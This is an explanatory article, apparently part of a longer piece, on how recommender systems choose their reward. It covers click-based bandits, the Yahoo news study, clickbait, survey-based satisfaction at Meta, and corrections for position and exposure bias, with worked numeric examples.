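# How recommender systems define reward: clicks, engagement and user satisfaction

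## What a recommender system does and where its reward comes in

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user of a service. The items can be videos, posts, products, songs, news articles, advertisements or other people's accounts. Recommender systems produce YouTube's home page and the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. A large service usually runs several. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) lists separate systems for feeds, comment sections, notifications, autoplay and account suggestions.

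Platforms use recommender systems because they have more content than any user can read or watch. In early 2021, more than 2 billion people used Facebook, and each had over a thousand posts that could have appeared in their feed on a given day, according to *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021). To choose among posts, the system needs a way to rate one choice above another. It uses a number called the reward, which engineers train or tune the system to make as large as possible. The reward might be based on clicks, minutes of viewing, return visits to the app, or a weighted mix of clicks, likes and replies. It might also be based on users' answers when the platform asks whether a video was worth watching.

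People who build recommender systems more often say "objective" than "reward", and they use the word for at least three different numbers, which enter at different points in the system. Following a single request helps show where.

### One request to a feed

Lada and colleagues, who worked on Facebook's feed, explain it with an imagined user, Juan, who opens the app a day after his last visit. Since that visit, his friend Wei has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel and his friend Saanvi has posted a video of her morning run. A Page he follows has published an article on how to view the Milky Way, and his cooking Group has added four sourdough recipes.

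The system first gathers candidates. On Facebook in 2021, these were all the posts that a user's friends, Groups and Pages had made since the user's last login, except deleted ones. Facebook also added older posts that the system had ranked for an earlier visit but the user never saw, and posts the user had seen that had since started a conversation among the user's friends. A service on which people mostly watch strangers' videos has no list of friends to start from. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes how such a service may instead run a version of its main model that is less accurate but needs less computation over the whole catalogue. At YouTube, this step cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*.

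Moderation filters remove items that break the platform's rules. On Facebook, a lightweight model then cut Juan's pool to about 500 posts, because the models that come next require too much computation to run on every post in the second or so that Juan waits.

For each post, those heavier models estimate how likely Juan would be to like it, comment on it, share it or watch it if he saw it. Recorded behaviour of this kind is called engagement. The models base these estimates on what Juan has done before. He often interacts with Saanvi's posts, and her video is recent, so the model gives it a high probability of a like. If he has engaged with videos more than with photos, Wei's dog photo gets lower estimates. Ranking posts by one response can also give a different order from ranking them by another. Juan may be more likely to like the running video than the Milky Way article, but more likely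 to comment on the article.

The system therefore combines the predictions into one ranking score for each post, usually a weighted sum, and sorts the posts by it. Because each post is scored separately, several videos can end up in a row, so a further pass adjusts the order for variety. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalises successive posts from the same author. Finally, Facebook mixes in posts from accounts that Juan does not follow, and then advertisements, according to the public description of Feed by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

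Now Juan scrolls. Each showing of a post to him is one impression, and the system logs it together with whatever he did in response. Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, give a compact notation for such a log. At step *t* the user sees a slate *sₜ*, meaning the set of items on offer, makes a choice *cₜ* from it, and gives a rating *rₜ*, which measures the user's satisfaction with the chosen item. The history up to the present choice is the list of all earlier steps:

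*hₜ* = [(*s₁*, *c₁*, *r₁*), (*s₂*, *c₂*, *r₂*), …, (*sₜ₋₁*, *cₜ₋₁*, *rₜ₋₁*)]

A recommender system is then a function π, called the policy, that turns a history into the next slate, *sₜ* = π(*hₜ*). The policy includes every step in Juan's example, from gathering candidates to the pass for variety.

The history contains the whole slate, so it records what the user passed over as well as what he picked, but not items he was never shown. The notation also separates the choice from the rating, since a person can click on a video and regret it a minute later. In real logs, most ratings are missing. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) contrasts the dense record of clicks, watches, likes and skips with questionnaire answers, which exist for only a small subset of items.

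The log feeds back into the system at two speeds. Engineers retrain the models on it from time to time. Yao and colleagues noted that commercial systems hardly ever updated their models after every interaction, because the infrastructure was too difficult to build. The system's summary of the individual user, however, changes with every interaction. A single like from Juan this morning can change his feed this afternoon even though the policy is the same, because the policy now has a longer history to work from.

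### Three numbers that people call the objective

Suppose someone asks what Facebook's feed "optimises for". A reasonable answer could name any of three things.

"Reward" could refer to the label, which is the outcome that a prediction model learns to predict. A model of likes is trained on past impressions, each labelled 1 if the user liked the post and 0 if not, and training moves the model's estimates towards those labels. As Thorburn and colleagues point out, the goal is accuracy. Training doesn't favour showing people posts that they will like, so correctly giving Wei's photo a 2% chance of a like is as good a result as correctly giving Saanvi's video 60%.

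The ranking score introduces that preference. Someone has to decide how many likes a comment is worth and whether a predicted angry reaction should raise or lower a post's score, since neither can be determined from past clicks alone. Within one request, the feed maximizes this score by putting the highest-scoring of the 500 candidates at the top, subject to the adjustments for variety.

The reward could also be the company metric, the figure staff use to judge whether a change improved the system. They usually run an A/B test, in which the company gives randomly chosen users different versions of the system and compares the results. Suppose one version puts more weight on comments, and the metric is retention, meaning whether and how often users come back. If users of that version come back more often, the company keeps it. Such a metric describes a whole population over days or weeks, so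 the system cannot measure it directly from a single post. The metric shapes the feed indirectly, by determining which version the company keeps. Some companies automate part of that choice. Thorburn and colleagues cite Google and LinkedIn as cases where an algorithm sets the weights in the score to raise a metric that the score does not contain.

This division is sometimes less clean. Moehring and colleagues describe a design in which fixed rules assign a value to each kind of past action and a neural network learns to predict that value directly. The label and the score are then the same number, and the judgement about what a comment is worth is built into the labels instead of the weights.

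Facebook predicts clicks, other engagement and user satisfaction separately. Meta says its Feed uses more than 100 prediction models. Most predict actions such as clicking, commenting, sharing and watching, and one predicts whether the user would say in a survey that the post was worth their time. A few predict other people's behaviour. For example, one predicts whether a user's interaction with a Page's post will encourage the Page's administrator to share more in future, so a post can rank higher in the user's feed partly because their reaction would encourage later posts.

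Meta combines these predictions into what it calls a relevance score. Predicted angry reactions, hides and reports lower the score. The weight given to each prediction also varies from person to person. A like is strong evidence of value from someone who likes posts often, but time spent reading may be a better guide for someone who never presses the button. Meta's broader aim is to make the app valuable to people in the long term, and it concedes that no single prediction measures value perfectly. Logs don't record long-term value, so the score can only approximate it through proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for ones that are hard to measure.

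It is harder to find out which metric a platform uses to decide whether to keep a new version of its feed. Moehring and colleagues reviewed the disclosures that platforms make under the European Union's Digital Services Act. As of early 2025, these gave details about the input data but fewer about the predictions. Only TikTok and Snap gave any indication of how heavily different inputs counted, and no platform disclosed the metrics it used to judge its recommender systems or the teams that build them.

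Meta has since disclosed more about one of its video feeds in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Facebook asks a random selection of users how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta reduces the answers to two classes and uses them as labels to train a model. The model's prediction is one of several inputs to what Meta calls the "final value formula", which modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and moves down those with low predicted interest. Meta judged the deployments by a "tier 0" retention metric, presumably one of the metrics it ranks highest, and ran A/B tests on more than 10 million users.

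The feed is therefore ordered partly by a model's predictions of survey answers, and its success is judged by whether people return. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) describes the same arrangement at Meta with a different survey question, and measures retention by sessions per user. In the Reels tests, survey ratings, engagement and retention all improved, so Meta did not have to choose between them. Meta does not say which it would favor if a version raised ratings but reduced return visits.

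### Who picks the metric, and what it stands for

A company can choose to change its metric, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has testified that Meta did. Lee (2026) reports in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* that, in a deposition shown to a New Mexico jury in March 2026, Zuckerberg said time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and that the company had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017. At a separate trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, he described the newer focus as utility.

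The plaintiff's lawyer there showed jurors internal "milestones" that projected average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg disputed the lawyer's account of these figures, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. A company can forecast time spent without making it a target, and a defendant's testimony is weak evidence of which it was doing. Time spent still has some importance at Meta, which told investors on its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025 that better recommendations had led to 5% more time spent on Facebook and 10% more on Threads (Meta, 2025).

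Zuckerberg also explained why he expected utility and use to go together, calling it a "basic assumption" that if something is valuable, people will use it more (Fortune, 2026). Inferring value from the amount of use also requires the converse, that whatever people use more is more valuable to them. This is a much stronger claim, since habit can also keep people scrolling.

In the same testimony, he also described time spent as a proxy for how Instagram was doing against competitors such as TikTok, according to KQ2, a local television station. A rise in time spent does not show whether the app is doing its users more good or gaining on a rival.

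### One user and three videos

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of reward matters. Suppose the system has narrowed the candidates for one user to three videos: a sensational clip, a tutorial and a video by a friend. Suppose also that its predictions are exactly right, so prediction errors can't cause any problems.

| Video | Probability of a click | Minutes watched per click | Probability of a reply | Viewers who call it worth their time |
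|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sensational clip | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 | 30% |
| B: tutorial | 0.12 | 6 | 0.01 | 80% |
| C: friend's video | 0.20 | 2 | 0.08 | 70% |

The click and reply probabilities are per impression. The minutes are an average over people who click, and the last column gives the share of viewers who would say afterwards that the video was worth their time.

No video leads in every column. The clip draws the most clicks and the friend's video the most replies, while the tutorial keeps viewers watching longest and satisfies the largest share of them. Even a policy that has all twelve correct numbers cannot rank the videos until someone chooses the reward, and a different choice can put a different video first.

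## Expected clicks given the user's history

The simplest way to choose among the three videos is to rank them by the chance of a click. In symbols, the reward for showing item *a* after history *h* is

*r*(*h*, *a*) = E[click | history *h*, item *a* shown]

"Click" equals 1 if the user clicks on the item and 0 if not. E is the expected value, or long-run average, and the vertical bar means "given that". The average of many ones and zeros is the share of ones, so *r*(*h*, *a*) is the probability of a click. For the user in the example, this probability is 0.30 for the sensational clip, 0.20 for the friend's video and 0.12 for the tutorial, so the clip ranks first and the tutorial last.

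An impression the user never noticed counts as a 0, just like one the user noticed and rejected, so telling the two apart requires a separate correction.

A policy serves many users, so its value is an average over all of them:

*V*(π) = E*ₕ*[ Σ*ₐ* π(*a* | *h*) × *r*(*h*, *a*) ]

Here π(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the policy shows item *a* after history *h*. For each history, the sum weights each item's click probability by how often the policy picks that item. The outer E averages these sums over histories, with common ones counting for more. For the user in the example, a policy that always shows the clip scores 0.30, and one that picks among the three videos at random scores about 0.207.

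The history matters because people differ in what they click on. Suppose half of all visits come from this user and half from someone who clicks on the tutorial with probability 0.40, the friend's video with probability 0.20 and the clip with probability 0.10. A policy that ignores history and always shows the same video does best with the tutorial, which averages 0.26 clicks per visit. A policy that uses the history can show each person the video they are most likely to click on, and average 0.35.

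### Learning the probabilities by trial

Real systems have to estimate these probabilities, and a contextual bandit is a method for doing so while serving users. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits": a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must decide which lever to pull. "Contextual" means that the gambler gets some information before each pull. In a recommender system, that information is the user's history. Each round has four steps:

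1. The system observes the history of the user who has just arrived and the items available.
2. It chooses an item to show.
3. It records a 1 if the user clicks and a 0 if not. It gets no feedback on the items it did not show.
4. It updates its estimates and waits for the next visit.

The missing feedback in step 3 can prevent a system from correcting a low estimate. Suppose the first three people who see the tutorial happen not to click. A system that always picks the item with the highest estimate would estimate the tutorial's click rate at zero and never show it again, so it would get no data from the users who click on it 40% of the time. To avoid this, a bandit sometimes shows items with lower estimates, which is called exploration.

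The crudest version, ε-greedy, shows a random item with probability ε and the item with the highest estimated click probability otherwise. With ε at 0.1 and correct estimates, the policy in the example averages 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.207, or about 0.291 clicks per impression. Exploration therefore reduces clicks by roughly one per hundred impressions.

Upper-confidence-bound methods explore more selectively, by adding a bonus to the estimate for items that the system has rarely shown. One simple bonus is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the system has shown the item. Suppose the system has shown the clip 400 times and the friend's video 25 times, and its estimates are correct. The clip scores 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 and the friend's video scores 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, so the system shows the friend's video. If the estimate for the friend's video stays at 0.20, the clip takes the lead again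 after 20 more showings of the friend's video. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) describes a third method, Thompson sampling. This method keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws one at random from each range and shows the item with the highest draw.

In all these methods, the reward for a choice is complete once the user has clicked or moved on. Rewards that build up over many visits need a different approach.

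### The Yahoo news study

In 2009, Yahoo's front page had a panel called the Today Module, which featured four articles from a pool that human editors refreshed hourly. One of the four got a large picture and a summary. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu et al., 2010) treats the choice of this main article as a contextual bandit problem with a payoff of 1 for a click. Its algorithm, LinUCB, estimates an article's click rate as a weighted sum of numbers describing the user, then adds an upper-confidence bonus.

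Li and colleagues tested the algorithms on logged visits instead of live readers. For a random sample of visits in May 2009, Yahoo had picked the main article at random from the pool. The researchers replayed this log one visit at a time and checked which article each algorithm would have shown. If it matched the article Yahoo had shown, they kept the visit and counted any click. Otherwise they discarded the visit, since they couldn't tell whether the user would have clicked on the other article. Because Yahoo's choices were random, the remaining visits give an unbiased estimate of the algorithm's click rate. The researchers tuned the algorithms on 4.7 million events from one day and evaluated them on about 36 million from a later week.

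Yahoo kept its click rates secret, so the results are given as multiples of the click rate from choosing articles at random. An ε-greedy algorithm that ignored who was visiting reached 1.596, and LinUCB reached 1.795, a gain of 12.5%. A policy that knew in hindsight which articles were most popular overall, but treated all users alike, reached only 1.615.

Most of the gain came from information about the user, since ε-greedy with the same information was already 10.8% ahead. Better exploration mattered more when data were scarce. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the events, a version of LinUCB that shares information between articles beat the basic ε-greedy by 20.1%, compared with 8.8% for ε-greedy with the same information.

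The study counted clicks and did not measure whether people read the articles or were glad they had.

According to *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026), neural networks are now more common than linear models like LinUCB's. One popular design, the two-tower network, turns the user and the item into two lists of numbers and scores how well they match. These designs include no exploration, so they can get stuck on a poor policy. Researchers have also combined neural networks with bandits, as in NeuralUCB, which adds upper-confidence exploration to a neural network. Bandits are still used for some jobs. For example, *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes an online shop that uses one to choose and order the recommendation modules on a page.

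None of the four steps requires the payoff to be a click. Netflix still uses a bandit but has changed the payoff. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that can combine playing a show, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up.

### Choices that the formula leaves open

Two engineers could both adopt "expected clicks given history" and build systems that behave quite differently.

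Recommender systems may differ in what they count as a user's history. Li and colleagues began with over 1,000 possible facts about a user, including age bracket, location and past activity on Yahoo, and compressed them into six numbers. Five measured how closely the user resembled each of five groups, and the sixth was a constant. Two people with the same six numbers got the same estimates, even if their tastes differed. YouTube's ranking now uses watch history, time of day and device, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*.

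History could also include what users say they want, though this can be awkward to add. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research newsletter that selects news articles for each subscriber. Its model represented readers by the articles they had clicked on and had no obvious place for the topics they had asked for, so the team had to build a second ranking process and merge the results.

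The engineers might also disagree about whether to score one click or a whole session. *Exposure-Aware Recommendation using Contextual Bandits* (Mansoury, Mobasher and van Hoof, 2022) describes a common simplification, the cascade model, which assumes that users look down a list from the top, click on the first item that attracts them and stop. If the list holds the clip and the friend's video, and each attracts the user independently of the other, the chance of a click is 1 − (0.70 × 0.80) = 0.44. If users can click on both, the expected number of clicks is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50.

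If reward is the total number of clicks in a session, a recommender can score higher by failing to show users what they want. YouTube gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The viewer clicks on a promising video, finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match, and tries more videos with the same result until the real footage turns up. A system that offered the footage first would have received only one click.

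Finally, they might disagree about whether to maximize the click rate, which is clicks per impression, or the total number of clicks. Here are three hypothetical versions of a feed for the same user:

| Version | Items shown per day | Clicks per day | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short feed | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| Original feed | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Long feed | 200 | 30 | 15% |

The long feed adds 100 items that the user clicks on only 10% of the time. Total clicks rise by half while the click rate falls by a quarter. The same thing happens whenever the extra items have a click rate above zero but below the current average. A team will therefore pick the short feed if it compares click rates and the long one if it compares total clicks. Similarly, PPC Land reports that Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, told an interviewer that a video's click rate predictably falls as it reaches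 people beyond its core fans.

Li and colleagues could treat the two goals as equivalent because each visit had exactly one main article and the algorithm could not change the number of visits. The formula for *r*(*h*, *a*) has the same limit because it takes an impression as given and does not determine how many there should be. A platform that wants more clicks can also lengthen the feed or send more notifications, so the question becomes how much people use the platform in total.

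A click total can also include clicks that the recommender system did little to cause. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) examined six months of logs from a mobile news app where readers could also find articles through headlines, categories, search and notifications. On days with a logged recommendation list, the list contained the clicked article only 11.29% of the time, compared with 9.13% for a baseline drawn from the same day's candidates.

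### Clicks that mislead

Clickbait is a title or thumbnail that promises more than the item delivers. Upworthy, a website that mastered clickbait early, ran thousands of experiments in which it randomly showed users different headlines for the same story. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with more than 205 million impressions. In one, four headlines for a story about cannabis had click rates ranging from 0.58% to 0.94%. Across the experiments, each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise the average rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. The effect is small, and a negative headline can be honest, but the extra clicks cannot mean that readers got a better story,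 because the story was the same under every headline.

*Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (2023) handles this by giving each item a click rate and an average value after the click. An item's creator can change the click rate, but not the value, by rewriting the description. In the running example, the share of viewers who call a video worth their time can stand for the value. Multiplying it by the click rate gives 0.14 worthwhile views per impression for the friend's video, 0.096 for the tutorial and 0.09 for the clip, which drops from first place to last.

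Creators also adapt to what the platform rewards. In the theoretical model of *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), ranking by engagement encourages creators to invest in both quality and tricks such as clickbait, and it can leave users worse off than random recommendations would.

In 2011, YouTube optimized its recommendations for clicks and views. According to Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*, a YouTube speaker later said this may have encouraged sensational titles and thumbnails. When YouTube added watch time to the system in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. A team maximizing clicks would have reversed the change. YouTube kept it because it believed the change gave viewers more value, though the fall in views alone can't show whether it did.

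Accidental clicks do less damage if they are spread evenly across videos. If they added 2 percentage points to every video's click rate, the three rewards would become 0.32, 0.22 and 0.14, and the order would stay the same. The order can change when accidental clicks are more common for some videos than others. If the tutorial appeared where users often tap by mistake and gained 10 percentage points, its reward would rise to 0.22, above the friend's video at 0.20, even though users wanted it no more than before.

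Clicks can also miss value entirely. A headline like "City library to close on Sundays from March" gives most readers all they need, so they have no reason to click. "You won't believe what the library is doing to your Sundays" gives them almost no information and will probably get more clicks. Higley and colleagues note that many newsletter readers only read the headlines, so their clicks may not show whether they are satisfied. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed over 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and found that people had shared around 75% of forwarded links without clicking on them first. This shows that an item can matter to someone who never opens it, though it doesn't prove that the headline was informative.

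A click made in anger is harder to classify, because the user may regret it or may have good reason to find out what an opponent is saying. Either way the reward is 1, the same as for a click made with delight, so the bandit raises its estimate for similar posts and shows more of them. Khritankov and Pilkevich simulated what happens if each click also strengthens the user's interest in an item. Interest kept growing under all four policies they tried, including one that chose at random, unless users sometimes lost interest for other reasons. The growth depends on their assumption that clicking strengthens interest, which may not hold for clicks made in anger.

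### Why systems still use clicks

Recommender systems get far more clicks than direct reports of satisfaction. On the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, questionnaires appear on about 0.5% of video views and users respond to fewer than 2% of them, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. This amounts to less than one answer per 10,000 views. At Upworthy's average click rate, 10,000 impressions would produce about 139 clicks. Clicks also require no extra effort from the user, whereas questionnaires interrupt people, and POPROX got very few responses even to short weekly surveys.

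Clicks also arrive within seconds. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026) point out in *Impatient Bandits* that a reward based on long-term satisfaction might take several weeks to observe, which slows learning. When the pool of news changes every hour, a reward observed next week comes too late to help choose today's main article. Pan and colleagues call click rate a simple but strong baseline and consider it a reasonable reward for advertisements, where the click itself may be the goal.

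The main argument against clicks is that users click before watching or reading, so a click can only reflect how the item looked from the outside. More data won't fix this, because a million impressions give a very precise estimate of how tempting a title is without making the value of the video any less uncertain.

How much this matters depends on how closely appeal and value are correlated among the candidates. Yahoo's editors had already chosen every article for quality, so an algorithm maximizing clicks could do only limited harm. On an open platform, anyone can upload a video with a title written to attract clicks, and no editor has checked that the video matches its title.

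## Being shown an item versus liking it

After a recommender system shows a user an item, the user may notice it, click on it, like it, and later be glad to have spent time on it, but they can drop out at any step. One person scrolls past a tutorial without noticing it, while another enjoys a sensational clip and regrets the time an hour later. The system logs what it showed and what the user clicked, so engineers have to infer whether the user noticed the item and, usually, whether they liked it.

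When a user doesn't click, the item may have had no appeal, or the user may never have looked at it. The examination model separates these explanations by splitting the click probability in two:

P(click) = P(noticed at this position) × P(click if noticed)

Both factors apply only to items the system has shown. P(noticed at this position) is the probability that the user notices the item, which depends only on where it appeared. P(click if noticed) is the probability that the user clicks on an item they have noticed, and it measures the item's appeal to that user. The model has no term for whether the user liked the item.

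### Where people look

The model grew out of eye-tracking studies of web search, according to *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026). People looked mostly at the top left of the results page, a pattern called the golden triangle or F-pattern. Regular grids of items produce a similar pattern, but in image search, where the grid is irregular, people look more at the middle positions. Engineers therefore can't measure how often people notice each position in one layout and reuse the numbers for another.

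Streaming services mostly use carousels, rows of titles that scroll sideways. *RecGaze* (de Leon-Martinez, 2025) describes the first public eye-tracking dataset on carousels, in which 87 people each chose films from 40 screens. An initial analysis found the familiar F-pattern. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) examined the same recordings more closely and rejected every assumption it tested from web search. For example, given where people clicked, the positions they had looked at formed an L shape. These findings come from one carousel design and from people browsing freely, so they may not hold elsewhere.

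The examination model gives each position a fixed chance of being noticed. In the cascade model, where users look down a list and stop at the first item that attracts them, that chance depends on the items above. *Cascading Bandits for Large-Scale Recommendation Problems* (2016) gives the formula. If *wᵢ* is the appeal of the item in position *i*, then

P(item *k* noticed) = (1 − *w₁*) × (1 − *w₂*) × … × (1 − *wₖ₋₁*)

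Suppose a list shows the sensational clip, the friend's video and the tutorial, in that order, with appeals of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12. The user reaches the tutorial with probability 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, and clicks on it with probability 0.56 × 0.12, or about 0.067. If the tutorial were in first place, the probability of a click would be 0.12, nearly twice as high, although its appeal would be the same.

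The cascade model also changes what the system learns from each visit. The click formula gives every unclicked item a 0. In *Cascading Bandits* (2015), only the items above the click get a 0, because the model assumes the user saw and rejected them. The items below the click get neither a 0 nor a 1, so their estimates don't change. If the user clicks on the friend's video, the clip gets a 0, the friend's video gets a 1 and the tutorial is unaffected. If the user clicks on nothing, all three get a 0, since the model assumes the user read to the end. A user who gave up after the clip would therefore lower the estimates for two videos they never saw.

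Mansoury, Mobasher and van Hoof (2024), in *Mitigating Exposure Bias in Online Learning to Rank Recommendation*, change the size of these rewards. Users need more effort to find an item near the bottom of a list, so the researchers argue that a click there should count for more. Under one of their weights, log(1 + *k*) for position *k*, a click in fifth place is rewarded about 2.6 times as much as a click in first. They also want skipped items to be penalized more at the top than at the bottom, but their published update rule uses the same weight for rewards and penalties, so with the logarithmic weight the lower items are penalized more. The scheme is meant to spread exposure more evenly among items, and its rewards no longer estimate the chance of a click.

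### Correcting a click rate for position

Suppose item X appears in first place and gets 18 clicks per 100 showings, while item Y appears in fifth place and gets 12. X has the higher click rate. But if users notice the first place 90% of the time and the fifth place only 30% of the time, Y has twice the appeal:

| Item | Clicks per 100 showings | Times noticed per 100 showings | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
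| X, in first place | 18 | 90 | 18 ÷ 90 = 20% |
| Y, in fifth place | 12 | 30 | 12 ÷ 30 = 40% |
| Y, if users notice fifth place more often | 12 | 60 | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% |

The last row shows how much the comparison depends on the estimate of how often users notice each position. If users really notice the fifth place 60% of the time, the two items tie. An item's propensity is the probability that the system showed it to a given user, or that the user noticed it. The correction is only as accurate as the propensity it uses.

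Engineers can measure propensities by moving items around. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, propose swapping the top item with a lower one on a random selection of visits. The item's appeal stays the same, so any change in its click rate must come from how often users notice it. If X gets 6 clicks per 100 showings in fifth place and 18 in first, users notice the fifth place a third as often, which fits the 30% estimate. If X gets 12 in fifth place, 60% would fit better. The swaps give only these ratios, but ratios are enough for ranking because multiplying every propensity by the same constant leaves the order unchanged.

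Joachims and colleagues measured how a result's rank affects whether users notice it, using a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one at a random rank from 1 to 21. The estimated chance that users noticed a result fell with rank, to a low of about 12% of the chance at the top. They then used these estimates to train a new ranking on 21 days of ordinary clicks, and it beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live comparison.

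The method assumes that position affects only whether people notice a result. But people may also trust a result more because it is at the top, which makes them more likely to click it once they notice it. A estimate based on swapping results would wrongly attribute these extra clicks to noticing.

Instead of using swaps, some teams train two neural networks together on ordinary logs. One uses an item's content to predict its appeal, and the other uses its position to predict whether users notice it. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) explains why this can fail. If X always appears first and Y always appears fifth, the log shows only how often each is clicked, which is the chance that users notice it multiplied by its appeal. An 18% click rate for X could mean that 90% of users notice it and 20% of those click, or that 60% notice it and 30% of those click. More data of the same kind can't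 show which is right. Even in less extreme cases, the paper finds that these models rank items less well when the logged rankings were not random.

### Selection in the logs

The examples so far assume that the system showed the item. But it shows each user only a tiny part of the catalogue, made up of items it predicts the user will like. *DPR* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore writes the probability of an interaction as the item's relevance to the user multiplied by its probability of exposure. A missing click may mean that the user never saw the item, but many training methods treat every item without a click as one the user dislikes.

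Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation*, give an example from academic citations. A machine learning researcher comes across 90% of the relevant papers in machine learning but only 60% of those in physics, and cites 80% of the relevant papers they see in either field. The researcher therefore cites 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the relevant machine learning papers and 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the relevant physics papers. A system trained on these citations would rate physics as less relevant, although the two fields are equally useful to the researcher.

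Selection can also make an item look too good. Suppose a service with 10,000 users shows a horror film only to 1,000 horror fans, and 300 of them click on it, a click rate of 30%. If the other 9,000 users would click on it only 2% of the time, the average across all users would be 4.8%. The 30% figure is a good estimate for horror fans but far too high for the other users, and the log contains no evidence of this because the service never showed them the film.

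Xu and colleagues tested how much random data helps by adding increasing amounts of it to a model's training set. They used Coat, a dataset that combines ordinary feedback with questionnaire answers about randomly assigned items. The recommendations improved at first and then got worse. The researchers suggest that the system's own choices carry some useful information, since a fashionable coat gets more exposure partly because more people want it.

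### Weighting clicks by propensity

Inverse-propensity weighting extends the correction for X and Y to cases where every user has a different chance of seeing the item. Suppose a team wants to know what share of *N* users would click on an item if they all noticed it. For user *i*, let

- *rᵢ* = 1 if the user would click on noticing the item, and 0 if not;
- *oᵢ* = 1 if the user did notice it, and 0 if not;
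- *qᵢ* = the propensity, meaning the probability that *oᵢ* is 1.

The log contains a click only if the user noticed the item and found it appealing, so the recorded click is *cᵢ* = *oᵢ* × *rᵢ*. The estimate divides each click by its propensity and averages the results:

estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ*ᵢ* *cᵢ* / *qᵢ*

To see why this works, take one user. Since *oᵢ* equals 1 with probability *qᵢ*, its average value is *qᵢ*, and so

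E[*cᵢ* / *qᵢ*] = *qᵢ* × *rᵢ* / *qᵢ* = *rᵢ*

The propensity cancels, and on average the estimate equals the share of users who would click. For item Y, each of the 12 clicks counts as 1/0.30, or about 3.33, which gives 40 per 100 showings as before. Users who didn't click add nothing to the sum, so the team doesn't need to know which of them noticed the item.

The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one sample. If a user who would click has probability *q* of seeing the item, the weighted click equals 1/*q* with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is (1 − *q*)/*q*. The variance is 1 when *q* is 0.5 and 9 when *q* is 0.1. When *q* is 0.01, a single click counts as 100 clicks and the variance is 99.

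If X and Y are each shown 100 times, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for X's appeal and about 11 for Y's. The gap between 20% and 40% is then less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

A common remedy is clipping, which raises every propensity below some threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, Y's estimate falls from 40% to 24%. Its standard error also falls, but the estimate is now too low on average.

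Joachims and colleagues measured this trade-off with simulated clicks on search results that human judges had already rated. With few clicks, a method that ignored position did better than one that used the weights, and clipping helped. As clicks accumulated, the weighted method approached the performance of a model trained on all the human ratings, while the method that ignored position hardly improved. When they deliberately gave the weighted method wrong propensities, overestimating the small ones did little harm, but underestimating them could do a lot. For example, if the team assumed that only 10% of users noticed Y, its estimated appeal would be an impossible 120%.

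Weighting can't help when the propensity is zero. If the system never shows the tutorial to users under 20, the log has no clicks from them to scale up, and any guess about their tastes fits it equally well. Causal inference researchers call the requirement that every propensity be above zero "positivity". A system can meet this requirement by choosing some of the items it shows at random, which also lets its designers know the propensities exactly. In its news study, Yahoo chose articles at random from a small pool, so every article had the same propensity.

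Larger catalogues make this harder. An ε-greedy system with ε at 0.1 and three videos shows each one with a probability of at least 1 in 30. With 1,000 videos, the minimum is 1 in 10,000, and one click on a video shown that rarely counts as 10,000 clicks. Showing more items at random would reduce the variance but give users worse recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if Netflix chose all its recommendations at random, the probability that a user watches anything on a given day would fall by 16%.

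### How exposure produces more exposure

Systems retrain on the clicks that their own recommendations produced. An item that got more exposure in one round has more clicks in the next round's data, which may lead the system to show it again.

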